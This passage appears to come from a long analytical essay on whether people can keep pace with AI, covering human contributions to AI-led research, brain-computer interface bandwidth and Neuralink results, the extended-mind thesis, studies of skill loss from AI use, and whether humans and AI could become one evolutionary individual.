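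Anthropic compiled the index from internal messages and documents, and used its own models for the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Staff surveys have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the company's survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's size and framing. METR's earlier research also found that people's answers to such surveys were poorly calibrated.

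Even an accurate index would not measure what people contribute. It would count work as led by the AI whether the person who supervised it for ten minutes prevented a month of wasted work or merely approved what the AI was going to do anyway.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The company concludes that agents still need considerable steering, especially on complex work. But the count includes only successful tasks, and some of those might have succeeded without help, since a worried researcher may interrupt an agent that is doing fine.

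The same report contains signs that people's work is shifting. Teams that held office hours for colleagues with faulty experiments have seen fewer visitors, and one team has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements. High-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write, and people still set the research priorities.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, new employees repair a broken button, more experienced ones investigate why a network is slow, and the most senior decide which problems deserve attention. If AI takes over the less senior work, people with enough experience can move to more senior work. But AI is improving at that work too, and Claude Mythos Preview already makes better research decisions than people in most of Anthropic's comparisons. A person's choice was at least as good in about a third of cases, but a team would have to recognise those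 cases in advance to benefit.

### Shrinking to zero or moving elsewhere?

A better experiment could combine the strengths of these studies. Researchers would contribute unpublished questions, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues, and an agent would start on each one. At a random point the organisers would copy the run three times, much as Li and colleagues did with SilentTrain Bench. One copy would continue alone, one would get advice from an AI built by a different company, and one would get five hours of advice from an experienced researcher. All three would have the same computing budget, and reviewers would grade the papers without knowing which copy wrote each one.

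The comparison needs the second AI because, without it, a gain from human advice might only show that any fresh look at the work helps. The person has to improve the paper by more than the second AI does.

The organisers would also assign each adviser at random to one stage, such as planning the experiments, fixing faults or judging the results. They would repeat the trial with each new generation of models, using fresh questions and advisers of similar experience who had kept up their skills. If the human advantage fell at every stage from one generation to the next, people's contribution would be shrinking. If the advantage disappeared in fixing faults but held steady or grew in planning, their contribution would be shifting towards planning.

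Comparing how well people and AIs choose research questions needs a separate trial, because in the first design a person has already chosen the question. Researchers and AIs would each propose questions, agents would work on all of them, and experts would judge the results without knowing who had proposed what. The experts might have to wait years to see which discoveries proved important.

None of this is beyond the means of a large laboratory. Suppose the reviewers' scores on a six-point scale have a standard deviation of one point. With separate questions in each group, a trial that had an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point advantage, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would need

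2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.5² ≈ 63

questions per group. Copying the runs should reduce that number, since all three versions would share the same question and early work. At $3,000 a run, 189 runs would cost $567,000 for the use of the models, plus chips and reviewers. Detecting a quarter-point advantage would take four times as many questions. No trial could show that the human contribution was exactly zero, but an employer would stop paying for advice before then, once the improvement was worth less than the researcher's five hours.

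## How much information can pass between a brain and a machine?

If a researcher's advice is no longer worth the time it takes, one remedy would be to make her faster. Neural merging is supposed to do this by connecting her brain directly to the AI. Musk wants such a link so that people can keep up with AI, and Kurzweil expects it in the 2030s. The link would help her only if it carried more information than her eyes, voice and fingers already do. The brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) that paralysed people use today give some idea of how much it might carry.

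### From electrodes to words

Neurons communicate in spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode can pick out one neuron's spikes only from very close by, so the most precise brain-computer interfaces go inside the brain. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* describes how surgeons place Neuralink's N1 implant in the skull while a robot inserts flexible threads into the brain. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes.

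To move a cursor, the user tries to move a hand that no longer works. Four steps follow:

1. Each electrode measures the voltage around it thousands of times a second.
2. Software registers a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold, and counts the spikes in short intervals of perhaps 20 milliseconds.
3. A program called a decoder converts the counts into an intended movement and moves the cursor.
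4. The user sees where the cursor went and corrects it.

Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when the user tries to move right and 10 times when he tries to move left. If it fires 25 times, a simple decoder moves the cursor right at half speed. One neuron is unreliable, so the decoder combines many and gives the most weight to those that best predict the movement. It learns these weights while the user watches a moving cursor and imagines steering it.

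A speech BCI records from brain areas that control the lips, tongue and jaw while the user tries to talk. A decoder estimates which sounds the user is attempting, and a language model chooses the most likely words. If the signals fit "bear" and "pear" equally well, the model picks "pear" after "I ate a". The language model makes the text more accurate, but part of each sentence then comes from the software.

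### Counting bits

One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. In a common test of cursor control, the user selects highlighted squares on a grid of N squares, and the score is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

The formula comes from on-screen keyboards, and it uses N − 1 because one key only deletes mistakes. Wrong selections are subtracted from correct ones because each takes another selection to undo. If a user makes 70 correct selections and 10 wrong ones in a minute on a grid of 900 squares, he has 60 net correct selections, or one per second. His score is log₂(899) × 1, about 9.8 bits per second.

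Doubling the number of squares adds only one bit to each selection, so a very high score requires selecting squares very quickly. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk's prediction that users will beat the record "by orders of magnitude". To reach 1,000 bits per second on the same grid, a user would have to select about 100 squares every second.

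Typing and speech need a different calculation, because English is predictable. A reader who has seen "Thank you very muc" learns almost nothing from the next letter. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the average at about one bit per character. A fast typist who manages 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, therefore produces

2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

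A lecturer speaking at 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits per second. A study of 17 languages that measured information differently put speech at 39 bits per second, so these estimates are accurate only to within a factor of a few.

A score of 10 bits per second on the grid also overstates how much information a user could convey by writing. Each selection on a 30-key keyboard counts for nearly five bits, so a user with that score would pick about two letters a second, or 25 words a minute. Letters in ordinary text are partly predictable and carry only about one bit each, so the text would convey about 2 bits per second. Software that guesses the rest of a word can make up some of the difference.

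### What paralysed people have achieved

In a Stanford study from 2017, three volunteers controlled a cursor at 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, reached 9.51 in 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. By January 2026, several participants had reached the 8 to 10 bits per second that Neuralink gives for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and one, Nick, had exceeded 10 in his first week. These figures come from Neuralink's own announcements, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*. Participants who assigned letters to imagined finger movements typed up to 40 words a minute.

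Academic groups have published more detailed results for text, usually with one or two participants. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that predicts which keys a user is trying to press. Francis Willett et al. (2023), Sean Metzger et al. (2023) and Nicholas Card et al. (2024) each decoded attempted speech.

| Method | Participant | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Wrong words |
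|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted typing (Scientific American) | Person with a spinal cord injury | 22 | Spelled letter by letter | 1.6% |
| Attempted speech (Willett) | Woman with ALS | 62 | 125,000 words | 23.8% |
| Attempted speech (Metzger) | Woman who had a stroke | 78 | 1,024 words | 25% |
| Attempted speech (Card) | Man with ALS | about 32 | 125,000 words | 2.5% |

ALS is a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Even the fastest of the four systems was only half as fast as ordinary speech, and the fastest systems got about one word in four wrong, which makes conversation difficult. Card's participant spoke more slowly but used his system at home for hundreds of hours.

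Trying to speak with paralysed muscles is tiring, so Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) asked four people with ALS or a stroke to imagine saying sentences instead. A decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary got between 26 and 54 percent of the words wrong. It also picked up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, for instance while they silently counted shapes. The group therefore kept the decoder locked until a participant imagined a password, which the system recognised more than 98 percent of the time.

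In November 2026 Neuralink announced that American regulators had cleared it to start LINK, a larger trial of the kind that companies run before seeking approval. Silverman reports that the company has worked with more than 30 participants, up from 21 in January. The implant is still experimental, and it lets people control devices but does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

Ten bits per second is an enormous gain for someone who could not use a computer, but a healthy person already gets that rate from a mouse and would have brain surgery for no benefit. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who was healthy, had a surgeon in Belize implant electrodes in his brain so that he could study his own speech signals. He lost the ability to speak for some days. The surgeon added the accompanying electronics in a second operation that autumn, but the wound would not heal, and early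 in 2015 Kennedy needed another operation to remove most of the equipment.

Devices worn outside the head avoid surgery but are slow. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, users reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with *Brainfingers*, a headband that picks up electrical signals from the forehead, and about 5 to 6 with a mouse. Neuralink reports a higher figure for the mouse, so scores from different tests are only roughly comparable.

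### A speed limit of ten bits per second?

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, collected measurements from almost a century of research and found that people take in information, choose and act at about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing. Musk's case for a faster link assumes that people have much more to say than they can type, which Zheng and Meister think is an illusion.

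Some of the examples come from tasks where slow hands can hardly explain the low rate of information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder memorised his in 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. If slow fingers were the limit, these rates should be far higher than those for typing, but they are not.

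Zheng and Meister call the mistaken belief "the Musk illusion". A person could do any one of about a thousand things (2¹⁰) in the next second, so she feels as if she could do them all at once. They predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit, although nobody knows what causes it.

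Arbaugh's record fits their prediction rather well. Many of the threads in his brain had slipped out of place, and he reached 9.51 bits per second with only about 15 percent of his electrodes working. Later participants had much better signals but scored only slightly higher. If electrodes were the main constraint, they should have scored much higher. But the grid test also limits everyone's score, because users have to find each new square by eye before they can move to it.

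The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. A perfect interface might therefore make a typist several times faster. Many people would like that, but it would not let her keep up with Buterin's imaginary AI, which thinks a thousand times faster than people do.

### Getting information in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related objection in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that people do not need a brain implant to receive data quickly, because the retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second, by his estimate, to a visual cortex that has evolved to interpret them. Sending the brain more data would do little for thinking or learning unless the parts that interpret the data also became faster. Those parts make up almost the whole brain, so Bostrom concluded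 that speeding them up would amount to building an artificial general intelligence.

Estimates of how much information flows through the eye differ widely, but all of them support him. *The restless brain* gives 10 billion bits per second arriving at the retina, 1 million leaving it through the optic nerve and 10,000 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex, and puts conscious awareness at 100 or less. Zheng and Meister calculate that the optic nerve carries up to 100 million. Even at 1 million, it carries far more than a person can consciously use.

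Writing to the brain is still valuable where a sense is missing. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) worked with a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through a BCI. Stimulating the part of his brain that handles touch let him feel the robot's grip, and cut the time he needed to pick up and move an object from 21 seconds to about 10. A retinal implant called PRIMA turns infrared images from a pair of glasses into electrical pulses. In a 2025 trial, it let most of the patients, who had lost their central vision with age, read letters again. A year earlier, Zheng and Meister had dismissed implants of this kind and recommended having a computer describe the scene aloud.

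Skills would be harder to transmit than pictures. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) considers copying one pianist's brain activity into another pianist. The pattern suits the reach and strength of the first pianist's hands and depends on corrections she learned by hearing her own mistakes. The second pianist has different hands and has made different mistakes. Jiang thinks stimulation could speed up practice but doubts it could replace practice.

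### What ten bits leaves out

Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. If a typist hits a key slightly harder, the text stays the same, so they don't count the extra force. This is a sensible way to measure typing, but critics object to using it to measure the whole brain.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, made the objection soon after the paper appeared. The university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that he found the case "airtight" for conscious tasks but expected much higher rates once unconscious processes such as walking were included. He and J. Andrew Pruszynski then published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, arguing that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second. A woman who trips on a kerb makes dozens of rapid adjustments to stay upright, few of them by conscious choice.

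*Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) made the same complaint before this dispute began. It argued that standard tests underestimate what the body can express because they reward people only for hitting targets set by someone else. A dancer hits no targets but can closely repeat a complicated movement, so the paper proposes measuring how much information the two performances share.

Paradromics, a company that makes implants with high data rates, tried to put a number on movement. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* assumes 14 groups of joints with ten positions each and records them ten times a second:

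14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This estimate is almost certainly too high because it treats every joint as free to jump to any position at any moment. When a person walks, their knees and hips move together and are nearly where they were a tenth of a second earlier. The company's argument about experience is stronger. A description of the Grand Canyon can give a blind person the important facts in a few bits, but not the experience of seeing it, which is what she wanted.

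These replies give good reasons to build better implants for people who have lost sight or movement. They give weaker reasons to build them for a healthy person who wants to keep up with AI. Her balance already works, and sending the AI a perfect record of her posture would not help her understand its next proposal any sooner.

### Content that never becomes speech or movement

A more promising answer from advocates of merging is that Zheng and Meister measured what people do, while a link might reach richer mental activity that never turns into behaviour. An architect, for example, may have a whole building in mind but be able to describe only one room at a time. Jiang, who otherwise doubts there would be large gains, accepts that nobody has measured this inner activity and that its speed is unknown.

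Jiang separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: how much signal an implant can record, how many distinct brain states software can extract from that signal, and how many of those states the user recognises as what she means to communicate. The numbers shrink drastically from the first to the third. Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes can produce about 200 million bits per second of raw voltage readings, from which a user gets about 10 bits per second of cursor control. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims that its device exceeds 200 bits per second on the company's own benchmark, but this figure measures how much information the device can pick up, and nobody has conversed at that rate.

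A decoder could still use brain states that the user never chose to send. If her brain reacted with surprise when the cursor went the wrong way, the software could reverse it before she did anything. Signs of attention, fatigue or doubt could similarly help an AI decide when to slow down or explain itself. But reading a word can activate it in her brain, and she may prepare a remark and then decide not to make it. If the AI treated these signals as decisions, it would act on choices she never made. If it waited for her to confirm each one, the speed at which she could confirm them would again limit how much she could say, even though the AI could learn a lot about her.

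Kurzweil wants part of a person's thinking to take place in the cloud. The best evidence that brain tissue can share thought at high speed is the connection between the brain's two halves, which contains about 200 million nerve fibres. Zheng and Meister estimate that a spike carries about two bits, so if each fibre fired once a second, the connection could carry up to 400 million bits per second. The true figure must be lower, because many fibres carry overlapping signals, but it is surely far above 10 bits per second. The halves exchange information without putting it into words, and an artificial extension connected in the same way would not have to rely on speech either.

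That extension would have to use signals the brain could interpret. Bostrom noted that computers exchange files in standard formats, whereas every brain develops its own way of representing things. The two halves of a brain develop together, but a computer would be connected to a brain that was already mature. People can learn to interpret unfamiliar signals. For deaf adults with cochlear implants, speech sounds like noise at first but becomes clear over several months. However, their brains already knew how to use words. It is unknown whether a brain could learn to use an entirely new layer of thought.

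Faster exchange between brain areas might also leave Zheng and Meister's limit in place. The brain already has hundreds of millions of internal connections, but people still follow one conversation at a time. To grow as Kurzweil expects, they would have to think about many things at once, and scientists do not know what prevents this.

### How many neurons would a link need?

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 84 million for every electrode in Neuralink's implant. Engineers have been steadily narrowing this gap. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording showed in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had been doubling about every seven years. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) describes the huge volumes of data that laboratories now have to process as a result.

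If implants for people followed that trend from 1,024 electrodes, with one neuron per electrode, they would match the brain's own connections only slowly:

| Connection to match | Fibres or neurons | Doublings needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve from one ear | 30,000 | 5 | 34 |
| Nerve from one eye | 1 million | 10 | 70 |
| Link between the brain's halves | 200 million | 18 | 123 |
| Every neuron | 86 billion | 26 | 184 |

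A useful device may need far fewer channels than the body uses. A cochlear implant uses about 22 electrodes to do the work of 30,000 nerve fibres, and many users can follow speech on the telephone. Progress could also speed up. In 2021 researchers recorded about a million neurons in a mouse by making the cells glow when active and filming them through a microscope. But they captured only about two images a second, and the method required genetically altered neurons and a window in the skull.

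If this trend continues, Kurzweil's devices will not arrive in the 2030s. Even if the number of channels doubled every year, an implant would need almost 18 years to match the connection between the brain's two halves. His timetable depends on replacing electrodes with something that improves much faster.

### Links without electrodes

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which raised about $252 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI. The company wants to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals with ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain. It hopes to avoid placing any implant in brain tissue.

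Ultrasound, as researchers use it today, measures changes in blood flow rather than spikes. When neurons become active, nearby vessels widen and more blood flows in, which changes the echo. The images can show activity in patches about a tenth of a millimetre across, but the blood takes a few seconds to respond. Someone speaking at 160 words a minute would finish a ten-word sentence in under four seconds. By then, the response to the first word might only just have peaked, and it would have blurred into the responses to the other words.

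Whitney Griggs and colleagues (2023) used ultrasound to tell which of eight directions a monkey was planning to move in. A choice among eight carries 3 bits, so one attempt every three seconds would give at most 1 bit per second. Researchers could get more information from each image if they learned to distinguish more thoughts, but a faster scanner would not help, because ultrasound detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the brain activity that causes them.

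The molecules might get around this. Mikhail Shapiro, another founder of Merge Labs, has developed gas-filled protein shells that reflect ultrasound, and some versions can respond to the calcium that enters a neuron when it fires. An ultrasound device could then track the firing more directly. Human neurons do not make these proteins, so they would probably need gene therapy to supply the genes, and a healthy person might hesitate over gene therapy in the brain as much as over surgery.

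Subsense, which Kurzweil advises, plans to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, where some substances can travel along nerves into the brain. The particles would sit beside neurons and exchange signals with a device outside the head. This is closer than anything else in development to the tiny devices he predicts. As of September 2026, the company had not begun testing it in people. It would have to get enough particles to the right places, work out which signal came from which neuron, and show that the particles could safely stay in the brain or leave it.

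### What would count as evidence

A healthy volunteer who used a brain implant to move a cursor at 20 bits per second would beat anyone with a mouse. That would be good engineering but poor evidence for Kurzweil's version of merging, because she would only be issuing commands faster. Answering hard questions correctly through the implant would not be enough either, because the AI could be supplying the answers, as it can through an earpiece.

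A task from memory sport would test more clearly whether a link can put information into a mind. The order of a shuffled pack of cards contains about 226 bits. Suppose an ordinary volunteer received it through a link in one second, the experimenters switched the link off, and she recited all 52 cards five minutes later. She would have taken in the information nearly 13 times as fast as the memory champion, and with the link off, no computer could have prompted her. If she could do this repeatedly with new packs, Zheng and Meister's limit would no longer apply to what people can take in.

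Kurzweil predicts that the extended part of the mind will think, as well as memorise quickly. Testing this prediction requires a task that the AI cannot do without the volunteer, such as designing a house for her to live in. One group of volunteers would work with an AI through a neural link, and another would use the same AI with the best available screen and voice controls. To support the prediction, the linked group would have to make decisions in minutes that took the other group days, weigh several parts of the design at once, and explain their choices. The experimenters would then disconnect everyone and ask a month later whether they still wanted their houses, in case the link had changed their preferences instead of conveying them to the AI.

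## Does daily reliance on AI amount to merging?

Some writers believe people have begun merging with AI, although a link that shares thought between a brain and a computer may be decades away. Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had started. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, calls the merge "a present reality" because language models learn from human writing, use human concepts and reflect human values.

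AI's origin in human thought does not show that anyone has merged with it. A town library also consists of human thought, but a woman whose letters are in its archive does not become wiser when it buys new books. Similarly, if her letters were in a model's training data, she would gain nothing when the model improved. A better argument for merging starts from what people do with their tools.

### Otto's notebook

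Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that part of a person's mind can lie outside the body. Andy Clark is a philosopher who has written about human tools for decades, and David Chalmers later set out Good's argument as a list of premises.

Clark and Chalmers began with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose and press the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape, people would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

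Clark and Chalmers's main example is about belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street" and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

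They did not think that everything a person can look up is part of her mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it has four features:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

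They were unsure about the last condition, because people can pick up beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of these conditions for everyone except people unusually dependent on computers.

### A chatbot that remembers

Chatbots now store facts about their users and draw on earlier conversations, so they resemble Otto's notebook more than the internet of 1998 did. Whether they meet the first condition depends on the user. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, but most of them do not consult it constantly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, reports that 700 million users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, an average of fewer than four a day each. Otto would probably consult his notebook more often than that. Others rely on chatbots more. In a Pew Research Center survey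 published in December 2025, about three in ten American teenagers said they used one every day.

Anyone with a phone and a signal can usually access a chatbot, but trust is a harder condition to meet. Otto can accept what is in his notebook automatically because he wrote it. A chatbot sometimes invents things, so a sensible user checks the answers that matter and therefore fails the third condition, automatic acceptance, which a credulous user would meet.

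In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that fears about AI resemble Plato's worry that writing would ruin memory. He points to human Go players, who began to make more original moves after AI had beaten the best of them. He also wants people to become better at judging which AI outputs to trust. This is good advice, but someone who follows it will treat a chatbot less like her own memory and more like a knowledgeable acquaintance.

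Only some of what a chatbot provides fits the fourth condition. If a user once told it that she is allergic to penicillin, the stored note is much like an entry in Otto's notebook. If she asks how a new tax law affects her, the software composes an answer that she has never seen, let alone accepted. The chatbot's record of what she already knew is therefore the part that most plausibly belongs to her mind. But for the merger thesis to hold, the part that produces ideas she could not have had alone would also have to belong to it.

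*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category between work that a person directs from within and work that extends into outside resources. A writer might accept a sentence an AI suggests and feel that it was what she meant, although she had not yet thought of it. "Midtended" describes this better than "extended" does, and it leaves open how much of the sentence is hers.

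### Connected to a mind or part of it?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. They joke that, on this reasoning, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replied that a single brain cell does not think either, yet it is part of something that does. His reply shows that a part need not think by itself, but we still need a way to tell which of the many things connected to a person are parts, and the four conditions are supposed to provide one.

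Brie Gertler raises a problem that AI agents have made practical. Suppose a computer stores Otto's beliefs and desires, uses them to make plans, and has a robot carry the plans out. If those records are part of his mind, then whatever the robot does while he sleeps seems to be his own action. Most people would say that he only owns the robot that acted. Gertler avoids the conclusion by denying that stored beliefs are part of anyone's mind, even Inga's. She would count only what a person is conscious of as part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers had foreseen this answer and called it extreme, but perhaps the most consistent way to deny that Otto has the belief.

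The dispute is partly about how to use a word, as "The Extended Mind" acknowledges. The paper argues that "belief" *ought* to cover what Otto, a man with Alzheimer's, keeps in the notebook he uses as his memory. Under that usage, tearing up the notebook would be more like injuring Otto than damaging his property. A company that deleted a chatbot's memory of a user with Alzheimer's might deserve similar blame. But even if the notebook does hold Otto's beliefs, it doesn't make him more intelligent, because it only gives back what he put into it.

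### When someone takes the AI away

Clark and Chalmers observed that people get worse at a task when they lose a tool they use to think, as they would if they lost part of the brain. This alone is weak evidence of merging, since a carpenter also works worse without her saw. It would be stronger evidence if people who had used AI did worse without it than people who had never had it.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

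The study was not a randomised trial, and the doctors were much busier in the second period, when they performed 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 before. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the original rate. Tiredness or a different mix of patients could therefore explain some of the fall. Doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies also seem unlikely to lose their skill in three months, though they might lose the habit of looking carefully.

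Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
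|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

The ordinary chatbot let students finish problems without learning how to solve them. Hints removed almost all of the harm, so the harm came from how students used AI rather than from AI itself. Students at one school took the exam right after each practice session, so nobody knows how long the effect would last.

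Adults learning at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with a software library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, but because participants chose how to use the AI, those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn.

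The best-known study is weaker than any of these. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT released *Your Brain on ChatGPT* in 2025, before peer review. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain areas, and most could not quote a sentence from an essay they had just written. Lower brain activity during an easier task is not damage, though newspapers reported that AI was damaging people's brains.

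The claim of a lasting effect rested on a fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Only 18 participants returned for that session. Practice could account for the difference, since, as education researchers Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone pointed out, the group without help had already written unaided three times, while the ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time.

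Using AI can also leave people better off once they stop using it. In a 2025 trial with 194 Harvard physics students, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class, and in less time. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* finds the wider literature unsettled. It cites a randomised study in which students using ChatGPT wrote essays as good as those by students helped by a human expert, but did less to monitor and direct their own work. It also cites studies in which AI improved higher-order thinking, especially by offering feedback and options to compare.

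Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that AI may reduce students' own mental activity by substituting for it. A defender of the extended mind could answer that the skill has moved into the AI rather than disappeared, as the museum's address moved into Otto's notebook. That answer is fair as long as the student still has access to the AI. But the experiments cannot show that she has merged with it, because they would give the same results if she had come to rely on an older brother's help.

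### Could people and AI evolve into one individual?

Biologists have a stricter idea of merging. Well over a billion years ago, a microbe called an archaeon formed a partnership with a bacterium. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of animals and plants. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and cannot live alone.

In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether people and AI could together become a new evolutionary individual. The opening of their article, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, defines a transition in individuality. Independent units, such as genes or cells, become parts of a larger individual, and natural selection then acts on the whole. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*,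 the parts can then reproduce only within the whole. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, adds that the new individual is stable only if something restrains conflict among its parts. Cancer is an example of that restraint failing in a body.

| Requirement | Cell and mitochondria | People and AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | Yes | Partly: many people rely on AI, and AI needs people as a group to build and power it |
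| They reproduce only together | Yes | No: people have children without AI, and companies copy models without any particular person |
| Offspring inherit the combination | Yes | No, apart from shared devices and accounts |
| Selection acts on the combination | Yes | Nobody has shown this |
| Something restrains conflict | Mostly | Partly, through law, competition and the training of AI |

*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists what Rainey and Hochberg see as early signs of a transition: AI influences people's choice of partner and career, people train AI that then shapes their behaviour, and they increasingly depend on it for memory and decisions. These are all forms of influence or dependence, and none involves reproduction, which is what distinguishes a transition from an ordinary change in how people live.

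*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) points out that an AI device could "reproduce" if someone copied its algorithms to a device for the owner's child. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) develops this into a scenario in which every child receives an AI shaped by the parents' years of use. Families would then differ in their combination of genes and AI, and the more successful combinations would leave more descendants. Businesses might reproduce in a similar way. If a company stored its routines and knowledge in an AI, it could copy the AI to a new site and hire new people to work with it. The market would favour companies whose copies did well, and people would keep their jobs if they fitted in with the AI.

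The family route would be slow. Suppose that 1 percent of families have an inherited AI and that it gives them 10 percent more surviving children than other families. Their share relative to everyone else grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so they become half the population after

ln(99) / ln(1.1) ≈ 48 generations

At 25 years per generation, that is about 1,200 years, while Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is less than one generation away. AI could spread much faster if neighbours copied it from one another, but then children would no longer get it mainly from their parents, which would weaken the inheritance that the argument requires.

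Even a completed transition might disappoint people who want to share in the growth of intelligence. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg think people could become parts of an entity that AI coordinates. In his 2026 paper, Rainey compares them to mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but do not run it. Having invented AI would not protect people from that role. Hochberg is calmer about the prospect, noting that in many of life's great transitions the parts lost some autonomy and more stable forms of life emerged. That stability may be little comfort to the people who lose autonomy. Neither man claims that this will happen, and the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that Rainey's 2026 paper only sets out the conditions for it.

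Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who co-wrote the account of the singularity as a society of many minds, uses a looser standard for merging. Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, describes life, brains and AI as stages of one process, "computational symbiogenesis", in which separate systems combine into larger ones. In an interview with the same title as his book, Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, he argues that such mergers happen all the time. His examples include termites, which can eat wood only because of organisms in their gut.

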